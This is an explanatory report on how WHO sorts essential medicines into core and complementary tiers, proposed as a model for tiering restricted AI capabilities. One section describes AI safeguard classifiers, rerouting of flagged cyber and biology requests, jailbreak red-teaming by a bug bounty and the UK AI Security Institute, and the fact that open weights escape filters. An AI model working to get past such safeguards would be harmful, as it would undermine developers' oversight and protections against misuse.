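# WHO's core and complementary medicines lists as a model for tiering AI capabilities by the infrastructure they need

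## The essential medicines list and restricted AI capabilities

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a Model List of Essential Medicines, which a health system should have available at all times. The list has two tiers. The core list contains the minimum medicines that a basic health system needs. The complementary list contains essential medicines that require specialist diagnosis, monitoring, care or training, along with some placed there because of doubts about their cost. A medicine's tier therefore depends largely on the infrastructure needed to use it safely, meaning staff, training, equipment and monitoring.

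Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to divide their products in a way that looks similar to WHO's two tiers. In 2026 the American company Anthropic offered most abilities of its strongest model to any customer, but kept some abilities in cybersecurity and biology for organisations it had vetted. WHO's tiers could serve as a pattern for such arrangements, though how well they fit depends on what the medicines list does and what the AI company is restricting.

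### A model for national lists

The first list appeared in 1977. An expert committee revises it every two years, and the current edition, the 24th, dates from September 2025, according to WHO. Its original purpose was to improve access to essential medicines, according to Rethink Priorities' *An overview of the WHO Essential Medicines List*. In *25 years of the WHO essential medicines lists*, Laing, Waning and colleagues recall its reputation as a "peaceful revolution" in public health. The list helped establish that some medicines are more useful than others, and that many populations could not get the useful ones. Selection at first relied on experts' experience. Later committees asked for evidence and also added expensive products such as antiretrovirals, which treat HIV.

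WHO (2025) defines essential medicines as those that satisfy the priority health care needs of a population. The WHO committee that selects them considers how common a disease is, how well a medicine works, how safe it is and how its cost compares with its benefit. Of the 59 applications at the committee's May 2025 meeting, 31 proposed new medicines or classes of medicine and only one proposed a removal (WHO, *The selection and use of essential medicines*, 2026).

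An entry on the list names a drug and gives its dosage form, usually its strength, and sometimes its permitted use, so the same drug can be in both tiers. WHO's *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025* (2025) lists levetiracetam, an anti-seizure medicine, as core in tablet or oral liquid form and as complementary in the form of a solution for infusion.

The list is a model and has no legal force. Countries adopt it or adapt it to their own priorities. More than 150 have adopted it as a basis for public purchasing, supply and health insurance, according to the Pan American Health Organization's notice *WHO updates list of essential medicines to include key cancer, diabetes treatments* (2025). National lists differ from the model and from one another because, as Laing and colleagues explain, countries face different costs, disease patterns and prescribing habits. WHO deliberately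 allows some of this variation. For certain entries, it names acceptable substitutes, such as oxycodone or hydromorphone in place of morphine, and lets each country choose according to local price and availability. A medicine's inclusion on the list doesn't guarantee a product's quality, which remains the responsibility of the national drug regulator.

### Morphine, essential and controlled

The essential medicines list covers medicines that should be available, while a control schedule covers substances whose production, trade and use governments must restrict. The same drug can be on both, as morphine is.

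Morphine has been on WHO's list since the first edition and is now a core medicine in several forms, including injections, oral liquids and tablets. It is also a Schedule I drug in the *List of Narcotic Drugs under International Control* (2025), published by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB). INCB supervises the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961), a United Nations treaty with four schedules that carry different degrees of control.

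Controls on a Schedule I drug apply from factory to patient. Governments must limit its manufacture, trade, use and possession to medical and scientific purposes, and nobody may possess it without legal authority. Each year governments send the Board an estimate of how much they will need. *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, Boister's introductory note to the treaty, explains that a country's manufacture and imports together must stay within that estimate. Before a government authorises an export, it must see a certificate from the importing country. Manufacturers, traders and hospitals must record what they acquire and dispose of, and keep those records for at least two years.

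The treaty's preamble calls the medical use of narcotic drugs "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering", and one of the Board's duties is to ensure their availability for medicine and science. But most of the treaty's working provisions set upper limits. The annual estimate caps supply, and there is no minimum that a country must provide. The positive list fills part of that gap by giving a health ministry a reason to buy morphine, an insurer a reason to pay for it, and patients' groups a standard to hold both to.

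The two systems also classify by different tests. For the schedules, WHO assesses whether a substance is liable to abuse and can produce ill effects, and the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides. For the medicines list, a WHO committee weighs need, benefit, safety and cost, and then the facilities that safe use requires. Methadone and morphine are both in Schedule I, but morphine is on the core list while methadone for cancer pain is on the complementary list. Glatiramer acetate, an injection for multiple sclerosis, is also on the complementary list, although it is not a narcotic. A medicine's place on the core or complementary list is therefore not a judgment about how likely people are to misuse it.

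Neither system has secured a fair supply of morphine. Median consumption in high-income countries is between 5 and 63 times that in poorer ones, according to PAHO's *People with medical needs are “left behind in pain” reveals new report*. Tarrafeta (2026), in *Controlled medicines*, reports that high-income countries receive more than 95% of the world's medical opioids and low-income countries receive 0.03%. Strict control is one cause among several. In a WHO survey with respondents from 105 member states, more than a third pointed to legal and regulatory barriers, while respondents in low- and middle-income countries commonly reported irregular supply for lack of money. These figures cannot separate the effect of control from the effect of poverty, but they do show that listing a medicine, even for nearly fifty years, does not guarantee its supply. WHO (2025), in a guideline on controlled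 medicines, asks governments to pursue both wide medical access and prevention of non-medical use, and cites the Board's judgement that current efforts are failing to balance the two.

### Frontier capabilities and safeguards

A frontier AI capability is a kind of task that only the most capable AI models of the time can do. The class changes as models improve, so a capability can leave it even if the task stays the same. In June 2026 Anthropic singled out cybersecurity and research biology as two areas in which its newest models were strong enough to cause concern. In cybersecurity, the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software and carry out several stages of an attack.

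Cybersecurity and biology capabilities are both dual-use, meaning they can serve protective or scientific work as well as harmful work. A security engineer looking for a weakness to repair and an intruder looking for one to exploit may send a model identical requests. In biology, Anthropic tested whether models could predict how a genetic modification would affect the assembly of the outer shell of the adeno-associated virus, a small virus that gene therapy researchers use to carry genes into cells. The test used unpublished candidates from the firm Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's models did better than specialised protein models, though the company had not explicitly trained them for the task. Therapy developers need such predictions, but a person trying to design a dangerous virus could use the same skill. The test covered only a small part of that work, and Anthropic describes shell assembly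 as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

Developers respond with safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and account rules that limit what a model does for a user. Some filters are classifiers, automated systems that flag, block or redirect certain kinds of requests. Anthropic's classifiers are AI systems separate from the main model. When one of them detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of the main model, and the user received a notice of the switch. The classifiers also looked for distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one.

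Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist would have been sent to the weaker model for much of the working day, while a novelist or an accountant would hardly have noticed. At launch, the company redirected most requests in biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, because it preferred an early release with overly broad filters to a later one with precise filters.

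The filters are also imperfect. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the safeguards) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make such attacks take enough time and effort that they can be caught.

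### One model under two names

A developer trains a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds. Classifiers and account rules are separate from the weights, so a company that runs the model on computers it controls can offer different users the same weights with different safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are a clear example.

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. On 9 June it launched two successors. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with the classifiers in place. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went at first to the existing security partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that, less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards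 sufficient for a public release. The model released to the public was no weaker than the one Anthropic had held back, and the company said better safeguards had made the release possible.

The later versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follow the same plan, sharing one underlying model and one price. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. For most work, then, the public version is the full model. The restriction affects a narrow range of tasks, though it can be severe for those tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the system still routes many flagged questions to less capable models, and there are verification programmes for teams whose legitimate work suffers.

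Such a programme is a form of trusted access, which loosens a model's safeguards for vetted people or organisations. The loosening can be selective. In June Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed and its cyber safeguards still on, while its security partners had the cyber safeguards lifted. Security teams can now also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on two cheaper models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The restriction therefore applies to a capability in a given model for a given class of user, much as an entry on WHO's list covers a medicine in a given form. This method works only while the developer controls the weights. Once a company releases open weights, parameters that anyone may download, users can run the model without the company's filters.

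### The comparison in the literature

A limited search found no published proposal that uses the essential medicines list as a model for access to AI. The nearest ideas appear in five works. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes three access tiers, *BioTIER* (2026) describes separate access rules for verified biologists, and *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes preferential access for cyber defenders. *Position Paper*, by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), sets out the field of "model access governance". The essay *The Emergency Use Authorization for Intelligence* compares American AI policy with emergency drug authorisation.

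The accessibility model, though similar to WHO's approach, differs from it substantially. Its first principle is that access should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase, and should depend on demonstrated safety. This is closer to the reasoning behind a control schedule. WHO's committee starts with patients' needs, decides that a medicine should be available, and only then considers what a clinic must have to use it.

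Applying the two tiers to AI would first require deciding what to list, since "Claude Mythos" is the name of a product and "finding software vulnerabilities" covers both routine checks and preparing an attack. It would also require deciding what evidence puts a capability in the upper tier, and whether that evidence concerns how skilled honest users are or what dishonest users intend. If the tier depends on trained staff, monitoring and security, someone would have to confirm that these exist and notice when they lapse. A specialist who monitors a patient's treatment mainly protects that patient, whereas vetting a security firm protects people who may never have heard of it. WHO revises its list every two years, while Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 within six months. Who should decide is also an open question, because WHO's committee does not sell the medicines it selects, while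 Anthropic sets the conditions for its own model. It is also unclear who should help a hospital or software team in a poor country that needs a restricted capability but cannot meet the conditions.

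## How WHO assigns a medicine to the core or complementary list

A medicine usually reaches the WHO list through an application. Individuals, universities, companies, charities and WHO's own departments can apply to add a medicine, extend the use of a listed one or remove one. The committee that rules on the application also assigns the medicine to the core or complementary list.

### From application to decision

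Applicants can ask for a particular tier. According to WHO's report of the committee's 2003 meeting, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières asked for the antibiotic azithromycin to go on the core list. The committee agreed, but only for single-dose treatment of two infections. It also turned down a form of pig insulin that patients' associations had proposed, because it found too little evidence to single out insulin from any one species.

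Applicants follow a fixed format, and WHO encourages them to consult the committee's secretariat as they prepare their applications. WHO then publishes the applications for public comment. WHO (2021) opened that year's applications to the public on 19 April, two months before the committee met to consider them and the comments. For the next edition, applications closed on 6 November 2026 and the committee will meet from 3 to 7 May 2027, according to Pharma Industrial India's *WHO Opens Applications for 2027 Essential Medicines List Update*.

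WHO's paper on the procedure explains that selecting medicines for a list means comparing those for a given condition and weighing what each achieves against its cost. Approval by a drug regulator, which checks a product's efficacy, safety and quality, is not enough. Rethink Priorities quotes more rules from WHO's paper. The committee compares costs only among treatments of the same kind, so it does not compare a tuberculosis drug with a malaria drug. It may consider whether a medicine needs special diagnostic or treatment facilities. If good evidence on a priority disease is lacking, it may postpone the decision or rely on expert opinion.

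Rethink Priorities found no published formula for weighing these factors, and committees have been inconsistent about cost. Under the rules, cost alone should not exclude a medicine that meets the other criteria, yet the 2011 committee rejected the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane "due to cost". Sevoflurane has since joined the core list. The 2011 committee added the malaria drug artesunate without any cost analysis.

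Thirteen experts, each based in a different country, sat on the 2025 committee. According to WHO's summary of their meeting, they held that a cancer medicine should lengthen overall survival by at least four to six months in randomised trials. Panitumumab, for advanced bowel cancer, did not meet this threshold in previously treated patients, and its benefit as a first treatment was modest and uneven, so the committee rejected it. Most other decisions had no numerical threshold. Fremanezumab, which prevents migraine, worked better than a placebo, but no trial had compared it directly with propranolol, a much cheaper drug already on the list, and the committee could not justify the difference in price.

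The 59 applications in 2025 included proposals to add or remove medicines, as well as 10 applications for new uses of listed medicines, three for new forms and 14 on other matters, according to WHO. The committee added 20 medicines to the main list, 16 as core and four as complementary. It also extended the uses of seven listed medicines, deleted three medicines, and rejected new listings or new uses for 24 medicines or classes of medicine. The total rose from 502 to 523.

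These figures count medicines, and one application can cover many, so they do not give an acceptance rate. A centre at the University of Cologne proposed a group of cancer immunotherapies in a single application, and the committee accepted some pairings of drug and cancer and refused others. According to Rethink Priorities, about 70% of the 88 applications in 2021 succeeded.

The committee sometimes considers infrastructure when deciding whether to list a medicine at all, before it chooses a tier. A shortage of specialists can count against a medicine even though the complementary list exists for medicines that need them. Blinatumomab, which treats a form of leukaemia, requires a continuous 28-day infusion in each cycle and has side effects that need specialist management. The committee listed it anyway, judging the benefit strongly favourable and noting that standard chemotherapy also brings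 frequent hospital stays. For methylphenidate, which treats attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, the committee asked in 2021 for longer studies and for an assessment of whether poorer health systems could diagnose and monitor the condition. In 2025 it refused the drug again because the evidence on long-term use was too weak, and added that it was worried about the shortage of child mental health workers in some countries.

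### The two definitions and the clause on cost

In its notes to the 24th list, WHO describes core medicines as the most effective, safe and cost-effective medicines for priority conditions. It chooses these conditions based on their current and expected importance to public health and on whether they can be treated safely and cost-effectively.

The complementary list is also for priority diseases, so a complementary medicine is no less essential than a core one. It differs in that its use requires at least one of the following:

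- specialised diagnostic or monitoring facilities;
- specialist medical care;
- specialist training.

WHO puts a medicine on the complementary list if it needs specialized diagnostic or monitoring facilities, specialist medical care, or specialist training. WHO joins these with "and/or", so one is enough. A hospital could meet them by equipping a laboratory, employing a specialist or training existing staff. Some treatments need several of these. For example, baclofen for muscle stiffness in cerebral palsy can be delivered directly into the fluid around the spinal cord. A surgeon has to implant a pump, and staff have to adjust the dose over time and watch for withdrawal, which can be life-threatening.

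Under the definition, WHO may also list a medicine as complementary "in case of doubt" because of "consistent higher costs or less attractive cost-effectiveness in a variety of settings". A medicine is therefore complementary because it needs specialist infrastructure, or because the committee was unsure and the medicine was expensive or less cost-effective. WHO does not mark on the list which reason applied or which kind of infrastructure a medicine needs.

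A medicine may be on the complementary list because of its price, so the tier does not reliably show what infrastructure the medicine needs. A hospital manager who finds a medicine there cannot conclude from that alone that the hospital needs another specialist or a better laboratory. In principle, a medicine could also move to the core list after a price cut, even though a clinic would still need the same things to use it safely. A tiered list of AI capabilities would have the same weakness if a developer put a capability in the upper tier partly because it was expensive to run. Users would not know whether to improve their security or find more money. Recording the reason beside each entry would solve the problem for both lists.

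### The reform of 2001 to 2003

Cost once had a larger role. By the late 1990s the list had drawn complaints, which WHO (2001) summarised for its Executive Board. Critics said that the selection criteria and the influence of cost were unclear, that committees recorded too little of their reasoning, that some entries contradicted WHO's own treatment guidelines, and that others had no supplier. WHO proposed standard applications, systematic reviews of the evidence, outside review and published reasons for decisions.

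It also proposed keeping the two tiers. The complementary list would hold drugs for priority diseases that were cost-effective "but not necessarily affordable", or that might need special skills or facilities. Under that wording, a high price alone was enough to make a medicine complementary.

The committee first used the new procedure in April 2002. According to WHO (2003), the evidence was public before the meeting and interested parties could comment on proposed changes, but independent experts made the final decisions in private and then published their reasons. The 2002 list kept affordability in the definition of the complementary list. Of its 325 medicines, 79 (24%) were complementary.

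At the same meeting, the members discussed whether to merge the core and complementary lists back into one because, as WHO recorded a year later, the criteria for separating them had become blurred. Earlier committees had moved medicines for priority conditions to the complementary list simply because they considered the medicines expensive. Drug prices differ between countries and change over time, so the committee considered affordability a poor main criterion.

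Reviewers then went through every medicine on both lists, using the WHO Model Formulary, a reference book on how to prescribe the listed medicines. They began from the principle that an essential medicine belongs on the core list unless there is a specific reason to put it on the other, and they worked in this order:

1. If the formulary showed that use always required specialist care or facilities, they classed the medicine as complementary.
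2. If that was uncertain, they asked whether the medicine cost consistently more, or gave less value for money, in most settings. If it did, they classed it as complementary.
3. If they were still in doubt, they classed it as core.

Cost thus became a tie-breaker rather than an independent reason to list a medicine as complementary. The wording on infrastructure also became stricter, changing from specialised services that "may be needed" in 2002 to services that "are needed" in 2003. WHO still uses the 2003 definitions almost word for word.

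The third step puts doubtful cases without a cost problem on the core list. Core status therefore shows only that nobody established a clear need for specialists, not that the medicine is simple to use.

In 2003, the committee moved 13 medicines from the core list to the complementary list, including methotrexate, dopamine and the epilepsy drug ethosuximide. It moved six the other way, including adrenaline injection and the contraceptive levonorgestrel. The sorting was incomplete because the committee skipped sections of the list that were due for a separate review. WHO dates its current procedure to 2001 and held a consultation on revising it in November 2023. The 2025 committee endorsed the consultation's main conclusions, which include publicising rejections more widely and deciding in advance which diseases most need applications.

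### Why one drug can be in both tiers

WHO assigns tiers to entries, so two very similar products can be in different tiers. The oral liquid of levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, contains 100 milligrams per millilitre and is on the core list. The concentrate for infusion into a vein has the same strength but is on the complementary list. Similarly, the tablets and oral liquid of valproic acid, another epilepsy drug, are on the core list, while its injection is on the complementary list.

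Both drugs are the same chemicals with the same effect on seizures in either tier, but staff must give them differently. The tier also doesn't reflect some serious risks. Valproic acid can cause birth defects, and WHO advises against it for women and girls who could become pregnant. That warning appears with both entries, because taking the drug by mouth does not make it safer in pregnancy. A prescriber would be making a serious mistake to treat core status as a sign that a drug is generally safe.

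In other cases, a medicine's tier depends on what it is used for. Baclofen tablets are as easy to take as any others, but the committee added them to the complementary list in 2025 because they support specialist treatment with the implanted pump. Doctors use the tablets to find out whether a patient responds before surgery, to supplement the pump while they adjust its dose, and to prevent or treat withdrawal.

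WHO also restricts some entries to a single purpose without changing their tier. Magnesium sulfate is a core antiseizure medicine only for eclampsia and severe pre-eclampsia, which are dangerous complications of pregnancy. Fentanyl patches are on the core list only for cancer pain.

WHO uses the symbol [c] for children, but its meaning depends on the list. On the core list, [c] beside a medicine or a strength means that there is a specific reason to restrict it to children, as with the weaker of the two ketamine injections. On the complementary list, it means that the medicine needs specialist facilities, care or training when the patient is a child. A separate symbol marks age or weight limits, such as the rule that infants under three months should not have ibuprofen.

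The tier therefore applies to a combination of drug, form, strength, use and patients. The advantage is that WHO can make the easy uses of a drug available in ordinary clinics without treating every use as easy, but the committee has more work because it must consider each combination separately. In 2025 it added new forms or strengths of 19 medicines on the main list and deleted particular forms of 20 others.

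### Medicines that moved between the lists

Clomifene, a fertility drug that stimulates ovulation, is the clearest example of a medicine being moved between lists because of the infrastructure it needs. The 2003 committee reviewed it because WHO had asked experts to identify medicines that might be obsolete. The committee noted that infertility is common and distressing, and that a systematic review had found the drug effective, with about one woman benefiting for every three treated. Clomifene was on 20 of 25 national lists, but WHO had no clinical guidelines on infertility. The committee kept the drug but moved it to the complementary list "in view of the need for specialist care", and did not cite price as a reason.

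The 2025 transfers moved medicines to the core list, and the reasons varied more. The committee moved the medicines for multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which the standard drugs do not cure. When WHO recorded this move, it described the complementary list as, for example, the level of secondary care, and the core list as the level of primary care. These descriptions are simpler than the official definitions, which do not mention levels of care.

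The summary gives no clinical reason for the tuberculosis transfer, but a change in treatment may explain it. TB Alliance's *Pretomanid’s Addition to the WHO’s Essential Medicine List Enhances Access to All* describes six-month, all-oral courses that entered WHO's guidelines in 2022 and replace older, toxic regimens. A local clinic can supply six months of tablets more easily than it can manage a toxic regimen. If that was the reason, the tier changed because the treatment had become easier to deliver, as it should on a list based on infrastructure.

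At the suggestion of a WHO department, the committee moved hydroxyurea, which treats inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease, to the core list, along with two clotting factors made from donated plasma for people with haemophilia. It then moved desmopressin, another medicine for bleeding disorders, to keep that group consistent. The 2003 committee had deleted desmopressin because the conditions it treats were too rare, and it had later returned as a complementary medicine. All these changes followed from different views of which patients a basic health system should serve, not from any change in the drugs.

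A committee most clearly stated what it intended by a tier when it considered semaglutide and related medicines, which lower blood glucose and body weight. Earlier committees had refused to list this class for diabetes in 2017, 2021 and 2023. In 2025 the committee listed it for adults with type 2 diabetes who also have obesity and either heart disease or kidney disease. It acknowledged that the price of semaglutide limited its use to well-resourced health systems. It still chose the core list, to stress that the medicines should be available in primary care, where most people with type 2 diabetes are treated. It argued that requiring referral to a hospital would delay treatment, add costs and shut out people in rural areas.

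This reasoning does not fit the written test very well. Under the definitions, the committee considers what a medicine requires and, if in doubt, what it costs. For semaglutide, it considered where patients ought to be able to get the medicine. Its answer is sensible, and a medicine that family doctors can manage has a fair claim to core status based on what it requires alone. But the tier then also reflects a goal for health systems and a hope that generic competition will lower the price, so it is not purely a description of existing clinics.

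### Core medicines that need specialists

Many core medicines need a good deal of infrastructure, so the tiers don't track infrastructure closely. The general anaesthetics isoflurane, sevoflurane and propofol are all core medicines, and using them safely requires training in anaesthesia and equipment to support a patient's breathing. The best explanation is that the core list describes the needs of a basic health system, not those of its smallest clinic. Such a system has to provide surgery, so WHO counts the operating theatre and its staff as part of the minimum.

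That explanation fits anaesthetics in general but not every drug in the same section of the list. Bupivacaine for spinal anaesthesia, an injection that numbs the lower body, is core, but ephedrine, which prevents the fall in blood pressure that can follow spinal anaesthesia during childbirth, is complementary. The same team would give both drugs in the same room, so any hospital with the staff and monitors to give bupivacaine also has what it needs to give ephedrine.

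WHO also splits the epilepsy injections between the two lists. Levetiracetam and valproic acid are complementary, while phenytoin, phenobarbital and lorazepam are core. The need for a needle therefore cannot explain the difference. Cost or the date of each application might, although WHO gives no reasons in the entries. Among antidotes, penicillamine is core and succimer is complementary, even though both are taken by mouth and bind toxic metals. The 2003 committee had moved penicillamine and 12 other medicines to the complementary list.

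The treatment for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, is the hardest case to reconcile with the definitions. In 2025 the committee put a combination of elexacaftor, tezacaftor and ivacaftor on the core list. The entry covers people aged two or older who have a genetic mutation that responds to the drugs, so doctors need a genetic test result before prescribing. The committee also acknowledged the combination's high cost and limited availability. A need for specialised diagnosis is enough to put a medicine on the complementary list, and when there is doubt, high cost also favours that list. In its summary, WHO justifies listing the medicines by citing strong trial results and the hope of encouraging cheaper generic versions, but it gives no separate reason for choosing the core list.

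The division is still useful to a health ministry planning its clinics, despite these cases. Clomifene, baclofen and the infused form of levetiracetam are in the tiers the definition suggests. But the tier is better evidence of what a medicine needs in some sections of the list than in others. Committees have built the list over nearly fifty years, mostly one application at a time, and the last systematic sorting of both tiers that WHO has described took place in 2002 and 2003. A list built this way tends to accumulate mismatches between neighbouring entries unless somebody periodically reviews all of them against the same test.

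### How long listing takes

Rethink Priorities looked at 15 medicines that WHO added in 2021 and found an average gap of 11.1 years between approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and listing by WHO. The gaps ranged from two to 27 years. The average is only a rough guide because the researchers chose the sample for convenience. Children may wait longer, since three of the medicines joined the children's list three to six years after the main one.

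WHO's own procedure accounts for only a small part of the delay in listing a medicine. Applications for the next round close six months before the committee meets, and the current list appeared four months after the May 2025 meeting. Most of the delay comes before an application arrives, or between a refusal and a new attempt. An applicant who fails has to wait two years for another hearing. Applications for long-acting insulin failed three times before one succeeded in 2021. The drug class that includes semaglutide was listed eight years after it was first refused.

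Rethink Priorities thinks the demand for evidence is the most likely cause of the delay. American regulators can approve a drug once it is proven safe and effective, while WHO's committee also wants to know how it compares with the alternatives, what it costs and how many people need it. Some of that information takes years of ordinary use to gather. Medicines with large and obvious benefits, including new cures for hepatitis C and immunotherapies for melanoma, have been listed faster. But urgency alone does not speed up listing. In 2021, during the pandemic, the committee considered no applications for COVID-19 treatments, because the list is meant for the longer term and the committee gives great weight to certainty about a medicine's value.

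The wait also depends on whether anyone has a reason to apply. In 2025 the committee noted that applications for new, patented and expensive medicines had grown considerably, and warned that equally important older medicines might have no sponsor because they were of less commercial interest. It asked WHO to develop a strategy for finding such gaps. A medicine that has a sponsor can still wait another full cycle if the evidence is incomplete. Risdiplam, for a muscle-wasting disease that begins in infancy, had promising trial results in babies without symptoms, but the researchers had reported them only at a conference. The committee declined to list it and invited a new application for 2027, once the results were published.

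## Who checks that the staff and equipment are in place

WHO decides which medicines need specialist staff or equipment, but it does not inspect clinics for them. A hospital can buy a complementary medicine without proving to WHO that it has either. Any enforcement comes from authorities closer to the patient. A health ministry can choose which facilities to supply, an insurer can choose what to pay for, and a drug regulator can forbid pharmacists to dispense a medicine until a doctor has shown that the patient's tests are up to date.

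Regulators seldom go that far. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did so for clozapine, a schizophrenia medicine on WHO's complementary list, until 2025.

### National lists and levels of care

A national list has to be more exact than WHO's, because a ministry must decide which of its facilities will stock each medicine. Kenya's Ministry of Health, in the *Kenya Essential Medicines List 2023* (2023), uses six levels of care where WHO has two tiers:

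1. community health services
2. dispensary or clinic
3. health centre
4. primary hospital
5. secondary hospital
6. tertiary hospital

Each entry in Kenya's list has one number, the lowest level of care at which the ministry expects staff to diagnose the condition correctly and use the medicine properly. To set it, reviewers ask whether the medicine requires special training, diagnosis, handling or monitoring, and at what level of care these are available. WHO's test for the complementary list is similar but also considers price. Kenya considers cost separately, when deciding whether to list a medicine at all, so a Kenyan level is better evidence of what a medicine needs than a WHO tier.

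Kenya's list puts oral rehydration salts at level 1, the local anaesthetic lidocaine at level 2, and most general anaesthetics at level 4 or above. This removes some of the oddities in WHO's list. For example, WHO puts spinal bupivacaine and ephedrine in different tiers, while Kenya puts both at level 4. Kenya also separates some medicines that WHO groups together. WHO lists methotrexate tablets and adalimumab, an injected antibody, as complementary medicines for joint disease, but in Kenya a primary hospital may use methotrexate while only tertiary hospitals may use adalimumab. Doctors must screen patients for tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis before giving adalimumab, and the supplier must keep it cold until it reaches the ward.

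Methadone shows how a WHO condition becomes a local rule. For people dependent on opioids, WHO lists it as complementary and says it should be used only "within an established support programme", which WHO doesn't define. Kenya lists methadone at level 4, the level of primary hospitals, but a hospital's general ward is not a support programme. The ministry therefore marks the entry "restricted" and confines it to clinics that provide medically assisted therapy for people who use drugs. A supply officer can check whether an order comes from the right kind of clinic, but the list has no procedure for confirming that the clinic's staff are trained or that counselling takes place. Narcotics law doesn't fill that gap, because it mainly addresses diversion and misuse.

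The "restricted" mark has the same flaw as WHO's clause on cost. Kenya uses it both for medicines that belong in particular programmes and for costly ones that insurers must reimburse, so a reader has to check each footnote to learn which reason applies. A few of the levels are also hard to explain. Kenya lists methylphenidate, the medicine for attention-deficit disorder that WHO refused in 2025, with a note that its use needs strict control and active monitoring. The 18-milligram slow-release tablet is at level 4 and the 27-milligram one is at level 5, although both need the same skills.

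Kenya's levels take effect mainly through funding and supply. The government uses the list to select medicines for its health coverage packages and expects all health workers to follow it. A central purchaser, the Kenya Medical Supplies Authority, delivers medicines to facilities down to dispensaries, according to Kenya's Ministry of Health (2023). If the purchaser keeps to the list, a dispensary will not receive a medicine meant for hospitals. But a level describes a type of facility, so a primary hospital remains at level 4 even after its only anaesthetist leaves. The ministry can correct a medicine's level if it proves wrong for the whole country, and it changed 60 in the 2023 revision. Whoever supervises an individual hospital has to deal with it if it falls below its level.

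South Africa's National Essential Medicines List Committee (NEMLC) publishes its medicines lists together with standard treatment guidelines, in separate editions for adult and paediatric hospital care (NEMLC, 2024). A further list covers the most specialised hospitals, and there the committee sometimes sets conditions for the patient as well as the hospital. According to NEMLC's *Tertiary and Quaternary Level Essential Medicines List* (2023), the committee approved gemcitabine for advanced pancreatic cancer in October 2023, but only as a single drug and only for patients who are still reasonably active. The patient's bilirubin, a blood measure of liver function, must also be below one and a half times the normal limit, so a doctor who follows the entry has to order a blood test first.

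India marks medicines P, S or T, for primary, secondary and tertiary care. The marks appear in a government price control order under the Essential Commodities Act. India's Department of Pharmaceuticals explains in the *Drugs (Prices Control) Amendment Order, 2022* (2022) that the letters show the levels at which a medicine is essential. It used the same wording for the previous list in the *Drugs (Price Control) Amendment Order, 2016* (2016). A company breaks the law if it overcharges for a listed medicine, but a village clinic can stock a medicine marked only T without breaking the price order, though other rules may apply to it.

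### Medicines and the tests they depend on

Many medicines are on the complementary list because someone must test the patient before or during treatment. WHO publishes a companion list of such tests, the Model List of Essential In Vitro Diagnostics, usually called the Essential Diagnostics List. It first appeared in 2018 and covers tests on samples such as blood and urine. The list is divided mainly into tests for communities and health facilities without a laboratory, and tests for facilities with one. For example, a nurse can do a rapid test for malaria or HIV in a village clinic, but growing bacteria from a blood sample requires a laboratory.

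This division is easier to apply than the one between core and complementary medicines, because a visitor can see whether a clinic has a laboratory, while people can disagree about what counts as "specialist medical care". A ministry can use the two lists together to work out what a complementary medicine requires. For adalimumab, it would look up the tests for tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis and check which of its hospitals can do them. For gemcitabine under South Africa's conditions, it would look up the bilirubin test.

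The ministry has to make these connections itself, because a medicine's entry on WHO's list does not usually name the tests it depends on. The entry for clozapine gives only the form and strength, tablets or capsules of 25 to 200 milligrams, so a hospital pharmacist who read only the list would not learn that patients need regular blood tests. The reason for the drug's complementary status is in the record of the committee's 2013 decision. In WHO's *Clozapine*, the committee noted that WHO's treatment guidance reserved the drug for people whose psychosis had not responded to other medicines, and only where a laboratory could regularly monitor their white blood cells.

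Kenya sensibly makes one national committee responsible for revising the medicines list, the Kenya Essential Diagnostics List, a list of medical supplies and the clinical guidelines, so it can add a test when it adds a medicine that needs one. But a diagnostics list can't ensure that all the monitoring a medicine needs is available. Hydroxychloroquine, for joint disease, calls for a yearly eye examination, which is not a test on a sample. And a laboratory that can count white cells once may not be able to do it every week for every patient on clozapine, with results back before the next prescription is due.

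### Whether listed medicines reach clinics

In health facilities in low- and middle-income countries, availability is about 62% for medicines on national lists and about 27% for unlisted ones, according to Rethink Priorities. One would expect a gap like this if ministries and insurers used the lists to decide what to buy.

The figures do not show how much of the gap is due to listing. Committees tend to choose widely needed medicines with a long record of use, which pharmacies might well stock anyway. A government may also leave out medicines it knows it cannot supply. In both cases, listed medicines would be more available even if nobody consulted the list. To isolate the effect of listing, researchers would have to track the availability of the same medicines before and after listing and compare it with their availability in countries that had not yet listed them.

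Availability is a poor measure of success for complementary medicines. A pharmacy that starts stocking clozapine raises the availability figure, but if the nearest laboratory that can do the required blood tests is a day's journey away, patients may be in more danger than before. A useful survey would count facilities that have both the medicine and the means to use it safely.

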